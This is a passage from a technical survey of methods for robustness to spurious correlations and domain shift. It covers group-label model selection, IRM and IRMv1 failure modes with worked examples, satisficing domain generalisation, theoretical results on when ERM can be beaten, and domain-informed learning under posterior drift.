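Group labels take work to collect, since someone has to notice the troublesome attribute and then record it for each example. Several methods, including JTT, avoid group labels in training but still use them in the validation data to choose the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

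GroupDRO, trained with group labels for all its data, fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM reached 73.5% with group labels used only to choose the model. On these datasets, using group labels to choose the model helped more than using them in training.

Average accuracy is a particularly bad criterion for deciding when to stop training, and a better one needs no group labels. Yang and colleagues compared stopping criteria on six datasets. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15 points lower than the oracle stopping point did. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class reduced that gap to 1.8 points. This probably works because the worst-served group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. It may work less well where the groups cut across classes of equal size.

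Methods that rely on group labels in training still need them, even with a good selection rule. Without any group labels, GroupDRO scored 68.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on Waterbirds. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints SubpopBench scores of 89.0% and 78.6% for GroupDRO with group labels. The missing labels therefore lowered the CelebA score by about 21 points.

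### Results from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues propose SCER, which acts directly on the features. It computes the average feature vector for each group. Differences between the averages of groups with the same label but different attributes indicate spurious features, while differences between those with the same attribute but different labels indicate relevant ones. SCER adds a term to the worst-group loss that steers the classifier away from the spurious features and towards the relevant ones. It needs group labels during training.

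SCER's worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, against 69.1% and 62.6% for ERM. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues had already reported 91.4% for GroupDRO in 2019, and Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 92.9% for last-layer retraining in 2022. The set-ups differ somewhat, but SCER's score is not evidence of progress since then. It appears to be far ahead of GroupDRO only because Park and colleagues compared it with a figure of 78.6%, which they copied from SubpopBench. The evidence of progress is slightly stronger on CelebA, where SCER is 2.5 points above the 2019 GroupDRO result, but it only ties with ElRep, another recent method.

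Other recent work tries to do without group labels. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, point out that many supposedly label-free methods still use group labels for model selection. Their method trains a model to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then retrains the classifier on a separate calibration set, with the classes equally represented and weights that depend on the model's mistakes and uncertainty. They say the method uses no group labels at any stage and report better worst-group performance on several kinds of data.

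Without group labels, a method needs some other information about which features matter. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a training set that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The labels would be the same if the task were to classify backgrounds, so no training objective could determine the intended task from these data alone.

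SupER, a method from Liu and colleagues, gets the missing information from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. A prompt such as "a bird" yields a map of the image regions that CLIP associates with birds. SupER uses these maps to separate the bird's features from all others, and predicts from the bird features alone. It uses no group labels in training, and Liu and colleagues report that its advantage over other methods is clearest when the test data include groups that were absent from training. Someone still has to specify that the task is about birds, but providing one word for the whole dataset takes much less work than labelling the group of every image.

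## Why do training penalties often fail to make a model more robust?

A penalty meant to make a model robust can fail in three ways. It can be zero for a model that still relies on unstable features, it can produce features that are stable across the training domains but not in a new one, or it can reduce ordinary accuracy more than it improves robustness. All three problems occur, but they seem to come from particular penalties and how people optimise them. IRM does beat ERM by a wide margin when the training domains clearly expose a spurious correlation.

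### IRM needs many training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training domains IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, some stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ unstable features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

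$\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between domains. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from $E$ training domains. Except in coincidental cases, the best solution to IRM's exact objective uses only the stable features if $E > d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer domains, it also uses unstable ones.

IRM's constraint doesn't always exclude unstable features, because a combination of them can satisfy it. Suppose there are two domains and two unstable features, each with variance 1. For positive examples, the features average 2 and 1 in one domain and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature alone relates differently to the label in the two domains. But their sum averages 3 for positive examples and -3 for negative examples in both domains, so the best classifier based on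 the sum is the same in both, which satisfies the constraint.

The sum of the two unstable features gives the right label about 98% of the time in training. A stable feature with average 1 and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time, so IRM's objective favours the sum. If both unstable features change sign in a new domain, the sum is right about 2% of the time. A third training domain in which both features average 2 would have ruled out the sum, because its average there would be 4.

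This is a problem for photographs, which may have many unstable features, because the datasets in DomainBed offer only two to five training domains each. Colored MNIST, where IRM first looked promising, has two training domains and only one unstable feature, colour, so two domains are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that their theorem was pessimistic, since the number of domains it requires grows with the number of parameters in the featuriser, but they reported that two domains were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their negative results to VREx and similar objectives.

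### IRMv1 can miss a dependence on colour

In practice, people use an approximation of IRM called IRMv1, which has a further fault. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by reducing Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape $X_1$ and colour $X_2$, each either +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label $Y$ 90% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training domain and 0.25 in the other. Exact IRM gives the rule $0.8X_1$, which ignores colour.

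With squared loss, IRMv1's penalty is zero if, in every training domain,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$$

Let $a$ be the model's output when shape and colour are both +1, and $b$ its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. For the opposite inputs the outputs are $-a$ and $-b$. Working out the two averages turns the condition into

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

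If this holds for two different values of $\beta$, the terms containing $\beta$ must balance separately from the rest. They balance if $a = b$ or if $a + b = 1.25$. Setting $a = b$ gives either the shape rule, with both outputs at 0.8, or a rule that always outputs zero. Setting $a + b = 1.25$ gives $a \approx 0.956$ and $b \approx 0.294$, or the reverse. These two rules also have zero penalty, although their outputs depend on colour.

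The rule is not the best one for either domain. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second, so the rule's output of 0.294 is too low. When both are +1, the average label is 0.95 in one domain and 0.93 in the other, so the output of 0.956 is too high. IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the outputs together would lower the loss, and the two errors cancel in that check.

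With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 selects this rule because it has a lower training loss than the shape rule. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Loss in training domain 1 | Loss in training domain 2 | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
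| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding more domains of the same kind would not help, because a rule that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for every value, so the penalty stays at zero. The result would change only if colour became much less reliable on average across the training domains.

The failure is real but narrow. ERM, IRM and IRMv1 all make the same yes-or-no decisions here, are right 90% of the time, and differ only in their confidence. For the original Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, the equation has no colour-dependent solution, and IRMv1 finds the shape rule. When Kamath and colleagues trained small neural networks on images, IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original problem. On their modified version, the two did about equally badly, although the theory predicted that IRMv1 would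 do worse.

### Features can match in training and differ elsewhere

Even a perfect measure of invariance can only be applied to the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear featuriser can have a tiny penalty and still fail elsewhere. Their featuriser uses only stable features for inputs close to the training data and all the features for other inputs. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training examples, but in a sufficiently different domain it behaves like ERM on almost every input. Kamath and colleagues point out that this construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the featuriser can in effect memorise them. The proof also shows only that such a featuriser exists, and ordinary training may never produce it.

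Experiments give a better idea of what happens in practice. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split a model's error in a new domain into four parts. They keep the network's features fixed and refit the last layer on different data, including labelled data from the new domain. This is a diagnosis, not a way to train a usable model. Here is the calculation with made-up numbers:

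| Last layer fitted to | Tested on | Error | Increase | What the increase means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, as usual | Training domains | 5% | 5 | The model underfits its training data |
| New domain only | New domain | 8% | 3 | The features separate the classes less well there |
| Training and new domains together | New domain | 15% | 7 | No single classifier suits all the domains |
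| Training domains, as usual | New domain | 40% | 25 | A shared classifier exists, but training did not find it |

The increases add up to 40%, the model's error in the new domain. Galstyan and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could identify an example's domain from its features. They applied both tests to ERM and several alternatives, including CORAL, DANN, IRM and GroupDRO, and found a different pattern on each of two datasets.

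In one variant of Colored MNIST, each domain has its own random colour for each digit. Nearly every method, including ERM, learned features that matched across the training domains but not in the new one. The features still separated the digits within each domain, but the classifier usually mislabelled more than 80% of digits in the new domain. Almost all of this error fell in the last two rows of the table.

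One exception was the HSIC penalty, which measures statistical dependence between the features and the domain. It made the features match in the new domain too, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as in training. With a larger weight, the features collapsed and the training error rose. Some of the researchers who introduced this method also introduced an earlier version of the dataset, so the result is not independent. But it shows that the invariance a penalty produces in training can hold in a new domain.

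The other dataset was Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. As training went on, the features became harder to tell apart by hospital, even in the new hospitals. But they also became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospitals, which was the largest source of error for the better models. Greater invariance was not associated with lower error. The features changed in this way even under plain ERM, so a penalty for invariance would not address the problem.

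Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet, froze its features and trained only the last layer. ERM's error in the test hospital was 7.7%, or 7.0% without weight decay, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. On the same frozen features, IRM's error was 8.1% and GroupDRO's was 7.8%. The frozen network and the one trained from scratch also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show that invariance caused the damage, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

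A relation can also be stable in every domain without being the best one to use. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that each predict the label in the same way in every domain. Using the first always gives a loss of 0.47, while using the second gives a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by domain. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, even exact IRM picks the second feature, which is worse than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

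### The penalty can cost too much accuracy

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) offers a simpler explanation for the poor benchmark results. The risk in a new domain equals the risk in the training domains plus the gap between the two. Penalties are designed to shrink the gap, but if a penalty raises the training risk by more than it shrinks the gap, the model does worse in the new domain than one trained with ERM.

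The *WILDS* results fit this explanation. ERM usually beat CORAL in new domains, but Sener and Koltun found that CORAL had the smaller gap between familiar and new data on seven of nine datasets. On the molecules, CORAL scored 18.4 on familiar data and 17.9 on new data, while ERM scored 27.8 and 27.2. The gaps are almost equal, so nearly all of CORAL's deficit on new data comes from its weaker performance on familiar data.

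Most methods minimise the training loss $L$ plus a weighted penalty. Sener and Koltun instead minimise the penalty among models that already have the lowest training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta')$$

A large network can usually reach a very low training loss in many different ways, so the penalty still has something to choose between. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. Their algorithm, satisficing domain generalisation (SDG), therefore restricts each training step. At step $t$ it looks for an update $G_t$ that lowers the penalty while staying close to ERM's gradient:

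$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_t - \nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert \le \frac{D}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The constant $D$ sets how far the update may differ from ERM's. This limit shrinks over time, so training ends with steps very close to ERM's. To save computation, SDG keeps the size of ERM's gradient for each parameter and at most reverses its sign.

Sener and Koltun tested SDG on seven *WILDS* datasets, giving each method the same training time and 20 combinations of hyperparameters. These are the methods' scores in new domains (higher is better).

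| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | CORAL with SDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

SDG improved CORAL on all seven datasets and put it ahead of ERM on five. (The paper's text says six, but ERM is still ahead by 0.1 points on Amazon.) The largest lead over ERM, 4.9 points on Camelyon17, is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's scores on that dataset. On DomainBed, SDG raised CORAL's average from 67.5% to 68.2%, Fish's from 67.1% to 68.1% and VREx's from 65.6% to 67.7%. ERM averaged 66.6%. More than half of VREx's gain came from DomainNet.

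The results only partly support the explanation. On the molecules, the camera traps and the computer code, SDG raised CORAL's performance on familiar data by between 4.6 and 9.9 points, and performance on new data rose too. On Camelyon17, SDG raised CORAL's accuracy in the new hospital by 15.7 points, but its accuracy in familiar hospitals barely changed, from 95.4% to 95.5%. CORAL was already more accurate than ERM in the familiar hospitals, where ERM scored 93.2%, so lost accuracy on familiar data cannot have been the problem on Camelyon17.

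SDG is also unsuited to the problem that IRM was built to solve, because it requires the lowest training loss and so rules out the shape rule on Colored MNIST. Sener and Koltun acknowledge that their approach makes no sense when performing well in familiar domains conflicts with performing well in new ones. SDG changed the Colored MNIST scores in DomainBed by no more than one point. Each pass through the data also took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long with SDG as with CORAL alone.

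Other penalties can reduce accuracy for different reasons, such as sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which IRMv1's condition leads to the shape rule and shifted the probabilities by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might. When they enforced the condition strictly, the only rule that satisfied it was the one that always outputs zero.

Another reason is that VREx can reward making predictions worse in the domain where the model does better. For example, if the risks in two domains are 0.1 and 0.3, raising the lower risk reduces the training loss once VREx's weight $\beta$ exceeds 10. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the penalty for cases where one source of training feedback is known to be more reliable than another. It treats the reliable source's risk as a constant in the penalty, so the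 penalty acts only on the other risk.

### Is invariance the wrong aim?

Many of these faults can be repaired, which suggests that the aim may be sound. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attribute the faults to the approximations and the optimisation. They proved that adding VREx's penalty to IRMv1's removes the false solutions in two-input problems like the one above. In the table of losses, the colour-dependent rule has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training domains, while the shape rule has 0.18 in both, so VREx's penalty on the variance between domains favours the shape rule.

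The combination adds two penalties to the training loss instead of one, and it is easy to set their weights too low to enforce invariance or so high that the model misses useful patterns. Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. They report strong results on six *WILDS* datasets, but they were testing their own method.

Optimisation settings as ordinary as batch size can affect the results. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven versions of IRM on Colored MNIST, averaging accuracy over varied test domains. The versions scored between 65.4% and 67.9% when each update used all 50,000 training images, as was usual in earlier work, and between 67.7% and 68.8% with batches of 1,000. IRMv1 scored 68.3% with the smaller batches, which was higher than any later version scored with full batches. Some of the apparent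 progress in IRM methods was therefore smaller than the effect of changing the batch size.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also warn against judging invariance by a single test domain. A model that predicted the opposite of the label associated with each colour in training would score 90% in Colored MNIST's usual test domain without using shape.

One repair that other researchers have tested is a limit on how much information the features carry, which Ahuja and colleagues added to help IRM when the stable features completely determine the label. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma found that this version's calibration was consistent across domains, meaning that its predicted probabilities were about equally trustworthy in each. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't imply higher accuracy.

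Penalties with the same aim can also act on a model quite differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derived the weight that a simple model ends up giving to a feature:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\right)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ is how much it varies between domains, $\mu$ is the weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of two types of penalty. Suppose a shortcut has $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$, and $m = \gamma = 1$. Without a penalty, its weight is 0.4. A $\lambda_2$ penalty, such as CORAL with matched means and covariances, removes the shortcut at a strength of 2.4. A $\lambda_4$ penalty, such as VREx, reduces the weight only to about 0.12 at that strength, and no finite strength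 reduces it to zero.

Under the same formula, the model keeps a steadier feature, with $\gamma = 0.1$ but otherwise identical, up to a $\lambda_2$ penalty strength of 24. A good setting therefore lies between 2.4 and 24, where the penalty removes the shortcut but not the steadier feature. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that penalties damaged stable features sooner with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192, probably because chance makes stable features look unstable in small samples. IRM behaved less regularly, with sudden drops at large strengths. All of this comes from small, controlled problems.

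The best recent evidence for IRM comes from experiments on text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, or created them by selecting which examples to keep. Each shortcut was more reliable in one training domain than in the other and misleading in the test domain. They froze a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and trained a linear classifier on its features, once with ERM and once with IRMv1.

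IRMv1 did better in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On film descriptions with planted words, for example, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On familiar data, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRMv1 also helped with a correlation that already existed in the data, between gender and profession in short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that the correlation differed in strength between the training domains and reversed in the test domain. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%.

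These tests suited IRM because each had one main shortcut and two domains built to expose it, which is probably close to the condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived. Even so, accuracy depended on the penalty's weight. When the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into film reviews, a weight of 10 raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 lowered it to 70.4%, although it made the model much less sensitive to the names.

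Domains that occur naturally may not expose the shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists uninformative domain labels among the main reasons invariance methods fail. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found in 2021 that IRM helped little on pairs of sentences when the domains were genres of text. It did better when they built the domains so that a known bias was more common in some than in others.

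## Does theory say when ERM can be beaten?

Theory gives conditions that depend on how new domains relate to the training domains. ERM has strong guarantees when new domains are mixtures of the training domains or are drawn at random from the same source. Another method can do better in principle if the training domains expose every unstable feature, if the model receives information about its current domain, or if the user knows roughly how the data will shift. Most of the proofs assume linear models, convex losses or unlimited data, so they explain only part of what happens in benchmarks.

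### Why ERM fails even on easy tasks

On Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour because shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. That explanation does not apply to classifying cows and camels, because the animal's shape determines the label. A model could ignore the landscape without losing accuracy, but ERM models still use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigate why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

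"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" defines a class of tasks that should be easy. The stable features completely determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, such as grass and sand, and is independent of the stable features given the label. The model receives the two kinds of feature separately, so it does not have to disentangle them. Linear classifiers can still learn to rely on the spurious feature because of two kinds of imbalance in the data.

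Nagarajan and colleagues call one of them a geometric skew. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), these weights had to grow as the training set grew, probably because larger samples contain harder examples. Cows on sand and camels on grass are rare, so small weights on the stable features are enough to classify them. The classifier can then rely largely on the background for the other examples.

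An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let positive shape values mean "cow" and negative ones "camel", and let the background be +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The hardest cow on grass has a shape value of 1, while the hardest cow on sand has a shape value of 4, because few cows are on sand. Likewise, the hardest camel has a shape value of −1 on sand and −4 on grass.

| Rule | Hardest cow on grass | Hardest cow on sand | Size of the weights |
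|---|---|---|---|
| Shape × 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Shape × 0.4 + background × 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 | 0.5 |

Both rules classify every training example with a score of at least 1, but the rule that uses the background has smaller weights, so max-margin training selects it. In a new domain, a cow with a shape value of 1 standing on sand gets a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

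Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Code the background as +1 or −1 and let $w_{\text{sp}}$ be its weight. Let $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the stable features that classify the minority examples and all the examples. Then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\min}\rVert} - 1$$

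If the minority needs only 4% of the weight that the full dataset needs, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. If the minority needs as much weight as the full dataset, the upper limit on the background's weight is zero, so the classifier ignores the background.

The other imbalance, a statistical skew, matters because training stops after a finite time. Suppose shape is always exactly +1 or −1 and the background, also +1 or −1, agrees with it with probability $p$. There is no geometric skew here, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But with weights $a$ on shape and $b$ on the background, and an exponential loss, gradient descent minimises

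$$p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

The background weight soon settles near $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, while the shape weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time $t$:

$$\frac{b}{a} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\right)}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the background's weight falls to a tenth of shape's after about 98,000 units of time, and to a twentieth after about 5.8 billion. This decline is desirable, but it is far too slow to help. The effect of example weights in GroupDRO fades according to the same calculation.

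To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one where the spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

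In easy tasks with neither skew, the linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues studied do not rely on the spurious feature. Harder tasks have further causes of failure, such as spurious features with many dimensions, so a method that removes one cause may leave the others. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that ERM's good results in DomainBed do not justify ignoring these failures. The results may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement.

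### Results in ERM's favour

A method can fail and still be as good as any other, if the data do not contain enough information to do better. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, give ERM a guarantee under one main assumption, that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from the same distribution of domains. The domains may differ in any way. With $n$ training domains of $m$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1 that does not change too abruptly, every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

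$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \;\le\; 2\big[\mathcal{R}_{n}(\mathcal{F}) + \mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})\big] + 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss in a new domain and $\hat{L}$ is the training loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}$ measures how well models in the class can fit random noise. For typical classes, the gap between ERM and the best model in the class therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that anyone who claims to beat ERM in theory should either prove a faster rate or show why their models extrapolate.

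The terms that depend only on $n$ do not shrink with more data per domain. This is a reason to prefer simpler models for new domains than for familiar ones. It also makes the bound useless for most benchmarks. With three training domains, as in PACS, and $\delta = 0.05$, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term alone adds 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. Because the bound is an upper bound on ERM's error, it also does not rule out a better method.

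Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), prove a limit that applies to every method. In their hard case, each domain in effect tosses a biased coin to decide the correct label of each of $k$ inputs, and the learner has to work out which label is more common across domains. More examples from the same domain only repeat the result of the same toss. Even with unlimited data from each of $n$ domains, the expected error above the best possible is at least

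$$c \cdot \min\left(\frac{k-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the least bias the coins may have and $c$ is an unspecified constant. If the coins are nearly fair, halving the excess error takes four times as many domains.

They blame the disappointing benchmark results on a shortage of domains. To test this, they trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with between 2 and 192 training domains, using default hyperparameters. In the test domain, colour agreed with the label half the time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

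| Method | 4 domains | 10 domains | 30 domains | 192 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| MLDG | 67.4 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| GroupDRO | 67.1 | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| CORAL | 65.9 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Mixup | 60.8 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| IRM | 55.0 | 66.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 |

Adding domains improved every method but did not help the others pull ahead of ERM. The experiment's design probably explains this. Wang and colleagues drew each domain's link between colour and label at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. With many domains, colour agrees with the label about half the time in the pooled data, so it does not help ERM predict the label. A shortage of domains cannot explain all of ERM's success, because ERM beat CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO on the molecule dataset in *WILDS*, which has 120,084 domains.

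A stronger claim for ERM comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. They treat the problem as a game with many rounds. In each round the learner picks a model, an adversary picks a new domain, and the learner suffers the model's loss there and can then update it. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

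$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t) - \min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

where $f_t$ is the expected loss in the domain of round $t$ and $\hat\beta_t$ are the parameters the learner chose. The second sum is the loss of the best single model in hindsight. The adversary may use only mixtures of a fixed set of domains or, in the harder version, combinations with slightly negative weights like those behind VREx. ERM, or a variant with added noise, is minimax-optimal in both versions, meaning that no method has a better guarantee against the worst adversary as the number of rounds grows. The negative weights make the problem exponentially harder to compute, but the amount of data it needs does not rise much.

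This result assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and unlimited data from each domain. It also concerns performance over a long sequence of domains, while a hospital that installs a model once cares about a single domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues defend regret by arguing that test domains are not chosen to be as harmful as possible, so judging a method by its worst case in a single round is too pessimistic.

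Other methods can beat ERM under different assumptions about the new domains. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, propose a method that discards any features whose average product with the label, or whose average square, differs between training domains. It then fits the most accurate predictor to the remaining features. They show that it has a lower worst-case risk than ERM if the training domains are diverse enough for every unstable set of features to show such a difference. However, the filter is strict enough to discard some stable features too. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the stable input $X_1$ has a variance of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, so the filter would discard it along with $X_2$.

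### When the correct label depends on the domain

All the results above concern models that predict the label from the input alone. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, ask what a model could gain from knowing something about its domain. They focus on posterior drift, where the correct label for the same input varies with the domain. In one of many examples from language tasks, five people rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life". Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator counts as a domain, no model given only the sentence can match all five.

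Domain-informed ERM minimises the same average loss as ordinary ERM, but its model $f(x, m)$ takes metadata $m$ about the domain as well as the input $x$. The metadata could be an annotator's age, a description of a drawing style or a set of unlabelled examples. Zhu and colleagues assume that domains are drawn at random from one distribution, and they measure average error over new domains.

Let $f^*_{\text{pool}}$ be the best classifier that sees only the input and $f^*_{\text{DI}}$ the best one that also sees the metadata, with errors $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ and $R^*_{\text{DI}}$. Let $\gamma(x, m)$ be the probability of the most likely label, given the input and metadata, minus that of the second most likely. Their Theorem 1 is

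$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}\{f^*_{\text{pool}} \ne f^*_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P\big(f^*_{\text{pool}} \ne f^*_{\text{DI}}\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. Metadata therefore help most when the classifiers often disagree on inputs whose label is fairly certain once the domain is known.

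In a simple example, two domains are equally likely and the input carries no information. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 in domain A and 0.2 in domain B. The average probability across the two domains is 0.55, so the best pooled rule always predicts 1.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Error of the pooled rule | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
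| Error of the informed rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The gap is 0.30. The two rules disagree only in domain B, which comes up half the time. The margin there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the same as the gap. The lower bound always equals the gap when there are two labels, because a classifier that does not choose the more likely label must choose the other one. The upper bound is 0.5.

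No method that predicts from the input alone can have an average error below 0.45 here, whatever penalty or weighting it uses. But a method can reduce the error in the worst domain, B. Guessing at random would lower it from 0.8 to 0.5, while raising the average from 0.45 to 0.5.

Metadata doesn't help when the label probabilities differ between domains but the best prediction is the same. For example, if the label were 1 with probability 0.9 in domain A and 0.6 in domain B, predicting 1 would be best in both, so the pooled and informed rules would have the same average error, 0.25.

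Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the gap in error. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two independent draws of the metadata for the same input lead to different best labels with probability at least $\epsilon$, then the informed classifier's error is lower by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the worked example, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the guaranteed gap is 0.15, half the true gap.

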